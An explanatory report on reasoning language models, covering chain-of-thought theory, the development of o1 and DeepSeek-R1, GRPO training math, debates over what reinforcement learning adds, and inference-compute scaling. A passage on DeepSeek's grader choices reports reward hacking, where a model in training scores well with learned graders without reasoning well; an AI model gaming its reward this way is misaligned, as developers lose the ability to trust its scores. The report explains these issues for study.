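# Reasoning in frontier language models: how it developed, what compute buys, and how it spread

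## What a reasoning model is and what it would mean for reasoning to be standard

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving a final answer. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and other developers soon released their own. Less than two years later, Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, called reasoning models "a standard part of modern model releases". Whether he is right depends first on what a trace does for a model, and then on what "standard" means.

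### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The surrounding software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. An answer of 200 words takes a few hundred runs. The text the model has already produced is input to the next run, just as the user's question is. *What exactly are "reasoning" and "thinking" models?*, an explainer, points out that a model that writes more before it answers is therefore in effect lengthening its own prompt.

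Each run of the model, or forward pass, goes through a fixed number of layers. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, does many calculations in parallel within a layer, but the layers run one after another, and a hard question gets no more of them than an easy one. This matters for problems where each step needs the result of the step before. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the model's depth limits the number of consecutive computations it can do without written steps, and T written steps can raise that number to T.

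Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated an upper bound on the number of consecutive operations in one pass of Gemma 3, a family of Google models. For the largest version, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the bound is 11,322 + 20·log₂T for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 operations to the bound, whereas writing one more token starts another pass through all the layers.

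*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrated the difference with a school arithmetic problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many are there now? Answering at once, the model gave 27. When the prompt led it to write out its working, it produced 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. To answer at once, the model has to do both the subtraction and the addition before the answer appears. If it has already written down the 3, it can read that number on later passes and only has to add 6.

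A 2026 model hardly needs a trace for a sum that small. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 got half of the questions right when they were hard enough to take a person about three minutes. The length of question that the best models get half right has doubled roughly once a year. With traces allowed, the comparable figure for software tasks doubled about every six months. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and the researchers attribute this to written-out reasoning, which they say has produced most of the gains since then.

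### Does the content of the trace matter?

Theoretical work mostly supports the simple picture. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve regardless of input length. A reasoning trace adds little power if its length grows with the logarithm of the input length, but it adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length. Li and colleagues proved that T steps are enough for any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. These proofs show that a suitable transformer exists, but not whether training would find it.

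*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what a trained model loses without its trace. In one test, a model receives a list of rearrangements of five objects and must find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as all of them in order. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every step solved lists of every tested length, from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased this trace just before the answer. Models that had never learned to write a trace failed as the lists grew.

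The same team then tested open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the trace lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the trace did.

The benefit of a reasoning trace does not seem to come only from the extra pass that each added token allows. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, and accuracy was about the same as with no added text. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. Later researchers did get some of the benefit from filler tokens, but He and colleagues proved that filler cannot replace the trace on the strongly sequential puzzles.

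### Four terms for training and computation

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. For reasoning models, the score often comes from automatically checking the final answer.

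Developers measure training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real numbers, such as a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

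Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer. A developer pays for training once and for inference with every question. A reasoning trace raises the cost of inference because each token in it requires another forward pass through the model.

### From a prompt to a way of training

The idea of having a model write out its steps is older than reasoning models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to 2017 work on arithmetic in natural language and to the "scratchpads" of 2021, where a model wrote down intermediate results. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. When researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter model to answer without steps, accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

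In 2022, researchers showed that changing the prompt could improve a model's reasoning without further training. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples into the prompt, and PaLM, a large Google model, went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". With that prompt, an OpenAI model rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier arithmetic set.

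The trick had limits from the start. Wei and colleagues found that it helped only models of around 100 billion parameters; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without it. On a test of common sense, adding Kojima and colleagues' sentence lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers of results with and without asking the model for steps. Asking for steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's output.

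A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can only draw out patterns the model learned in training. Sprague and colleagues concluded that the field should move beyond prompting, and one of the options they named was to train models more heavily to produce intermediate reasoning steps. Their paper appeared in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released a model trained this way.

OpenAI announced o1-preview on 12 September. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought productively, including noticing mistakes and changing approach when one fails. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, OpenAI's ordinary model, GPT-4o, solved 9.3% of problems on a single try (the accompanying text gives 12%), o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, which was not yet on sale,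 solved 74.4%. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer.

Independent testers noticed the change on smaller things. The newsletter article Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* lists puzzles that o1 got right, among them whether 20 pairs of dice can add up to 250. (They cannot: forty sixes make 240.)

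Even so, o1-preview was not a better product for everyone. On launch day, Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described the improved reasoning as a trade-off with real drawbacks, and OpenAI's human raters did not prefer the model to GPT-4o on some language tasks. OpenAI also showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning trace, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the unaltered trace for monitoring.

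Training now seems to produce most of the step-by-step reasoning that users once had to prompt for. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each. Telling a reasoning model to think step by step raised or lowered its average accuracy by about 3% and made it take 20% to 80% longer. Non-reasoning models still gained up to 13.5% from the instruction, although several became less consistent on questions they had reliably got right without it.

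### What the word "reasoning" claims

There is strong evidence that producing an intermediate trace improves a model's answers on problems with many dependent steps. Whether the model reasons as people do is a separate question. OpenAI compared o1 to a person who thinks for a long time before answering a difficult question. Raschka advises against taking the term "reasoning" literally, just as nobody should expect an artificial neural network to work like a brain. He defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace, and that definition is enough for measuring what such models can do.

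A trace is not necessarily a record of how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues examined 50 traces that had ended in a correct answer and found sound logic in all but two, but sound logic in a trace does not prove that the model's internal computation followed it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) leaves open the possibility that a trace is wrong, or that it did not cause the answer. The theorems of He and colleagues do not require the trace to be truthful or even readable.

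Much of the trace may also be unnecessary. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models partway through their traces and forced them to answer. On average, the models wrote another 760 tokens after their answer last changed. Stopping early saved 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by 2%. This is consistent with the erasure experiments, since a model can depend on the first part of its trace and gain almost nothing from the rest.

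### Three senses of "standard"

The launch of o1-preview shows why the senses need separating. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it from the first day, but they had to select it manually and could send it only 30 messages a week, a cap that rose to 50 within days. At launch, OpenAI (2024) expected GPT-4o to be more capable "for many common cases" in the near term. Reasoning was therefore available, but it was not the default for anyone and could account for only a small part of what people did with ChatGPT.

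Reasoning is standard in the sense of availability if every new frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest general capability at its release, can produce a trace. This sense is the easiest to check because anyone can consult release notes and documentation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the use of extra inference compute as "widespread across multiple developers". Raschka's example is GPT-5.6 of July 2026, which came in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings (controls for how long the model thinks). But "widespread" is weaker than "every", and a single new frontier model that couldn't produce a trace would disprove the claim.

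Whether reasoning is on by default depends on the product, and can be checked in its settings. The same model may have different defaults in a chat application and when a programmer calls it directly, or on free and paid accounts. Automatic model selection makes the default harder to define. OpenAI was already working in September 2024 on having ChatGPT choose the right model for each prompt, and under such a system only some questions get a reasoning trace.

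Actual use is the hardest to establish, because the records belong to the companies and the answer depends on whether one counts messages or tokens. If one message in ten triggers a 5,000-token reasoning trace and every message gets a 300-token answer, only 10% of messages involve reasoning, but they account for 5,300 of every 8,000 tokens, or about two thirds.

Many ordinary models write out a few steps without being asked, as Meincke and colleagues found, and these are a borderline case. If they count, reasoning was already common before o1-preview. But the term usually refers only to the long traces of models trained to produce them, and by that definition reasoning's share of use was close to zero in the summer of 2024.

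## How reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason

The best-documented example of this training is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That September, *Nature* published a revised account with more detail and some different numbers, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

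DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems with checkable answers. Software scores the model's own attempts, so nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems.

### The training loop

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, which means it had only been pre-trained. In a short prompt, the researchers told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They gave no advice on how to reason because they wanted to see what training alone would produce.

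1. The model writes 16 answers to each question, every one with its own reasoning trace. The answers differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
2. A program checks each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code on a set of test cases. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A separate reward, with equal weight, goes to answers that use the tags properly.
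3. The program compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training changes the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less so.

DeepSeek repeated the update 10,400 times, with 32 questions and therefore 512 answers in each, which took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia processors.

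Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

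Training gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a wrong answer contains nineteen good steps and one mistake, training discourages all twenty. It favors the good steps only over many answers, because they appear in correct answers more often than mistakes do.

### The objective in full

DeepSeek's algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to raise this quantity:

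J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ) − β·Dᵢ ) ]

with

ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ | q)/π_θ(oᵢ | q) − log(π_ref(oᵢ | q)/π_θ(oᵢ | q)) − 1

Here q is a question, G is the number of answers the model samples for it, oᵢ is the i-th answer, including its trace, and rᵢ is the reward for that answer. Σᵢ sums the terms for all G answers, and E averages over questions and sampled answers. π_θ(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the model with parameters θ writes oᵢ in response to q. π_old is the version of the model that wrote the sampled answers, and π_ref is a reference copy. The researchers choose the constants ε and β.

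Aᵢ is the advantage from the worked example. The ratio ρᵢ is needed because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, updating the model once per batch. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers. A ratio of 1.5 means the model has become 50% more likely to write answer i.

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1−ε or above 1+ε with the nearer limit. Together with the minimum, it stops the objective from increasing once an answer's probability ratio has passed the limit in the desired direction. With ε = 0.2, a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73 can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.73 ≈ 2.08 to the objective.

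In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit. The probability ratio can rise to 11 before clipping starts, and the lower limit of −9 never applies because the ratio can't be negative. Guo and colleagues found that a low ε cut off the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while a high one risked making training unstable.

Dᵢ penalizes the model for drifting from the reference copy. It is zero when both models give answer i the same probability, and positive otherwise. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the drift but didn't force the model to stay close to its starting point.

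An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically as large as the model, to predict the reward from a partial answer. This is hard when the model may reverse its reasoning later in a long trace. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need a second network. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore seems more convenient and takes less compute, but it doesn't seem to reach results that PPO can't.

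### R1-Zero: no worked examples

DeepSeek first ran this loop directly on the base model, without showing it any worked solutions, and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to the January report, its single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The *Nature* version gives 77.9%, above the 74.4% OpenAI had announced for o1. Both versions report that accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of many answers to each problem.

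Some other scores didn't change between the versions, including R1-Zero's 95.9% on MATH-500. The higher AIME score may come from allowing longer answers. Guo and colleagues doubled the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and accuracy and answer length jumped at that point.

Traces had been getting longer throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. Training can lengthen traces indirectly. If longer traces reach the right answer more often, they earn above-average rewards and become more probable. Accuracy improved mostly on hard problems. On the hardest of the MATH benchmark's five levels, it rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels quickly settled at 90% to 95%.

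The content of the traces changed too. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" and found that their number rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and became frequent after step 8,000, though the longer limit could again explain some of that last increase. One intermediate version broke off a derivation with "Wait, wait. Wait." and started over, which the researchers called an "aha moment". According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, comments from peer reviewers led the team to describe the model in less human terms in *Nature*.

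It isn't clear how much of this habit came from reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applied similar training to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base model already rechecked its work, and the training raised its accuracy without making it recheck more often.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was strong at mathematics, but it mixed Chinese and English within a reasoning trace, wrote text that was hard to read, and followed instructions poorly. To fix these problems, DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages.

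The team began by preparing a few thousand worked examples. R1-Zero wrote solutions, and software kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote traces in a conversational style, another DeepSeek model rewrote more of them to match, and people checked the output. DeepSeek then trained the base model to imitate these examples. Because of this stage, R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero tended to write "we". The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* warns against taking the vivid style as a sign of human-like intelligence.

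The team then ran the reinforcement learning loop, with an extra reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. This made traces more readable but slightly reduced performance. The team had the resulting model answer a large set of problems many times and kept only the correct answers, which produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model again on all 800,000. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with learned graders for helpfulness and safety.

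Guo and colleagues published scores, in percent, for every stage:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After worked examples | After first reinforcement learning | After 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
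| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The additional work made the model usable as a product, but it raised the AIME score by only 1.9 points, and R1 scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science. The worked examples at first lowered the AIME score by almost 19 points, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. To check whether R1 had memorized problems, DeepSeek also tested it on the 2025 AIME, which came out after training. R1 solved 75% of the problems, and o1 solved 80%.

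### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the result

DeepSeek tried and then abandoned a process reward model, a second model that scores intermediate steps. The aim was to reward each good step, so that a single mistake would not count against the correct steps around it.

The researchers had trouble using process reward models, which grade each step of a model's reasoning. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder still to judge whether one was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling would not scale. They added that when a model assigns the rewards, the model in training finds ways to score well without reasoning well, a problem known as reward hacking. Countering this requires retraining the reward model, which takes more resources. Process reward models did help to rank finished answers, but this benefit didn't justify the added computation during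 training.

DeepSeek also tried a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, the Go program, splitting answers into parts and exploring alternatives at each point. This failed because text can be continued in far more ways than a board game has moves, and the team could not train a model good enough to judge half-finished answers. The technical report presents these as DeepSeek's own failures, not as proof that the approaches can't work.

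### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

Before reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's base model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems on a single try. The training may therefore have made it do more consistently what it could sometimes do, rather than teaching it anything new.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

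pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct answers out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k shows roughly what is within the model's reach.

The team compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using six sets of mathematics problems. It ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

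In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% before training to 26.1% after 150 steps and 42.5% after 450, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 66.3% and then 64.3%. On similar held-out problems, pass@1 rose only from 25.1% to 28.3% over the last 300 steps, so much of the later gain on the training problems was probably overfitting.

Given enough attempts, a base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. The base model also assigned high probability to reasoning traces that the trained model had written. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more often but adds no fundamentally new ones.

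A base model given hundreds of attempts could guess the right number, so the team read its traces for the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. These samples are small, but the programming results also suggest that the model isn't just guessing, because a full set of software tests is very hard to pass by luck.

The length of training is a more serious limitation. That 7-billion-parameter run lasted 450 steps, against 10,400 for R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. In May 2025, researchers at Nvidia tested longer training with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, penalizing it for drifting from a reference copy that they reset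 regularly. They reported that it beat its starting model at many values of k and solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. However, the starting model had already learned from R1's traces, so it wasn't a base model like those Yue and colleagues used for mathematics.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps explain how both results could be right. It tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving others that it had solved before, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Pass@256 can therefore stay flat or fall even while a model learns to solve new problems.

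The same researchers sorted problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training on easier ones could lower it. Eight failures produce no advantage and so no learning, but the model may still solve the same problem in later attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of failing eight attempts in a row and a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

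*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is the missing signal, because the problems from which a model has most to learn are the ones it never solves, and these give it nothing to reinforce. The paper proposes a curriculum, a planned order of problems that leads up to the hard ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses instead on problems the model can no longer solve after training. It tests a variant of training that protects problems the base model solves only occasionally, and finds that most of the benefit comes from not losing them. The paper suggests that going beyond the base model takes something more, such as a curriculum, search, tools or the traces of a stronger model.

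*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the most convincing account of how making a model more reliable can enable it to solve new problems. A long solution is correct only if every step is, so the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost always fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model solves the problem 37% of the time on a single try. A pass@256 test would register this as a new ability, even though the model could already do every step.

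*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports a narrower result that also fits this. Training changed which outputs the models produced but left their internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

Reinforcement learning seems to extend what a model can solve in some cases, but there is little evidence that it routinely invents new kinds of reasoning. Most of the experiments used small open-weight models, and frontier models with far longer training may behave differently. Whether training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable matters less to users than it might seem, because a correct answer that turns up once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can pick it out from the other 255. Reliability also has plenty of room to improve. All six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared left single-try accuracy more than 40 points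 below what the base model reached in 256 tries.

### What the method needs

Guo and colleagues name three requirements: hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computation. The training loop also requires a base model that already succeeds sometimes. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 81% of groups of 16 answers will include at least one correct answer. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, fewer than 2% of groups will, and nearly all the computation is wasted.

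In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning improved larger base models but not those with 7 or 16 billion parameters. Even a 32-billion-parameter model reached only 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps. But the 7-billion-parameter models in Yue and colleagues' experiments improved a good deal, so what a model learned in pre-training presumably matters as much as its size.

Problems are chosen for training based on whether their answers can be checked. DeepSeek's training set for R1 had 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bugs to fix, plus science and logic questions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine. The science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, which made them easy to check, but a blind guess would earn the full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time.

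Even an automatic check can take work to build. The programming-contest sites don't publish their test cases, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs to generate them. The team discarded tests that correct solutions failed, then kept the ones that exposed mistakes in incorrect solutions.

### Grading answers that no rule can check

Many questions, such as those asking for an explanation in chemistry, have a known answer that can be worded in very different ways. A developer can give a second model the question, the reference solution and the new answer, and ask whether the new answer is correct. DeepSeek did this with some of the 600,000 reasoning examples for R1, but only to select examples for the model to imitate, not as a reward in the training loop.

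*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) removes the need for a second model to verify answers. After the model writes its reasoning trace, the method measures the probability that the same model then assigns to the reference answer. Training raises this probability, which favors traces that make the reference answer easier to predict. The method still needs a reference answer, so it doesn't work for tasks without one, such as writing a poem.

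For requests with no reference answer, developers can use a rubric, a list of specific criteria that a grader model checks one at a time. The criteria for medical advice might be that the answer names the likely cause, mentions the dangerous alternative, gives a safe dose and says when to see a doctor. An answer that meets three of four equally weighted criteria gets 0.75, and GRPO can compute an advantage from that score just as it does from ones and zeros. Specific criteria are easier to grade consistently than overall quality, but an answer can meet every criterion and still be bad.

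DeepSeek instead trained graders on overall preferences. For helpfulness, it had one of its models compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of winners and losers so the grader would not simply learn to prefer long answers. This produced 66,000 pairs. It trained a separate safety grader on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

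The helpfulness grader worked at first, but as training continued, the scores it gave kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, got worse. DeepSeek therefore used these graders only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), even that was feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Guo and colleagues say that large-scale training on tasks without a reliable grader remains an open challenge.

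## What longer thinking buys and what it costs

The long traces that R1 learned to write make each of its answers more expensive. Anyone who wants better answers from a finished model can spend even more by letting it write a longer trace, having it make several attempts, or running several copies that work together.

### Ways to spend more on one answer

The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is to have the model write a longer trace, which a higher effort setting does. Each extra step can build on earlier steps or correct a mistake in them. But a longer trace takes more time, because a model writes its tokens one after another. At 35 tokens per second, a trace of 20,000 tokens takes about nine and a half minutes.

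Late tokens also take more chip time to write than early ones. For each token, the chips have to read from memory both the model's parameters and a stored record of all the text so far, which grows with the trace. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) how fast all the chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. If each request came with 8,000 tokens of text, the chips could write about 20 billion tokens per second in total. With 128,000 tokens per request, they could write about 500 million, a fortieth as many. Some of that difference comes from processing the longer input before writing starts.

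Another way is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model has a 60% chance of choosing the right one on each attempt. With five independent attempts, the vote comes out right if at least three of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

(The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which three or which four attempts are right.) Five times the compute therefore raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%. With 25 attempts it would be about 85%, and with 101 about 98%. But voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer, so if the model has only a 40% chance of being right on each attempt, five attempts lower accuracy to about 32%, and more attempts lower it further.

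On a whole exam, voting may help less than this calculation suggests. A model that averages 60% might have an 80% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. Taking the majority of five votes raises accuracy on the easier half to 94% but lowers it on the harder half to 32%, for an average of 63%. If the model always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, voting doesn't change its score.

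Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because the right answer needs only more votes than any single wrong one. On a mathematics problem, the wrong answers often differ from one another. R1-Zero gained almost nine points on the AIME from voting.

Voting doesn't work for programs or essays, because two attempts are almost never identical, so something else has to select the best attempt. With a perfect checker, one correct attempt is enough, so a model with a 40% chance per attempt succeeds within five attempts 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of the time. An imperfect checker is much less useful when right answers are rare. If 1% of attempts are right, and a checker accepts all of those plus 5% of the wrong ones, only about one in six accepted answers is right.

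Several agents can also divide a task. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Unlike attempts in a vote, the agents work on different parts of the problem and exchange results. In early 2025, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI predicted that developers would train models to do this, and compared it to an organization growing by hiring more people. But if a quarter of the work consists of steps that must happen in order, no number of agents can finish it more than four times as fast as one agent, and every message between agents adds text for a model to write and read.

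Researchers still disagree about whether compute helps more in one long trace or in several short ones. The long trace is clearly better in at least one case, when each step of a problem needs the result of the step before. A model that runs out of room halfway through such a problem will do so on every short attempt, so voting among the attempts won't help.

### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

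The usual rule of thumb is that a model's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of inference compute:

score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(C)

Here C is the compute spent on each answer, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. OpenAI published the best-known example in September 2024, a chart of o1's accuracy on the AIME. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accuracy rose from around 20% to around 80% with 100 times more compute. That makes b about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 9 points for each doubling. Going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 would help as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000.

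The line can't stay straight, since another factor of ten would take the score to 110%. A curve that flattens at both ends is more realistic. On one such curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant. Going from 20% to 80% in two steps takes the odds from 1:4 to 1:1 to 4:1, so the constant is 4. The next tenfold increase brings the odds to 16:1, or 94%, a gain of about 14 points. The one after that brings them to 64:1, or 98.5%, a gain of less than 5.

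Such a curve could have a simple explanation, at least for repeated attempts with a good checker. A problem the model solves 10% of the time takes about ten attempts, and one it solves 0.1% of the time takes about a thousand. If a test has about the same number of problems at each level of difficulty, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved problems.

The evidence for the rule is weaker than its popularity suggests. OpenAI's chart has no numbers on the compute axis and shows only one model on one contest. Epoch AI notes that outsiders are estimating slopes from a small number of points.

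*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger experiment, which made the problems bigger while keeping the limit on thinking at 75,000 tokens. The results show how much thinking models do as a problem grows and whether it is enough. They don't settle whether the rule holds, because the experiment didn't vary how much thinking was allowed.

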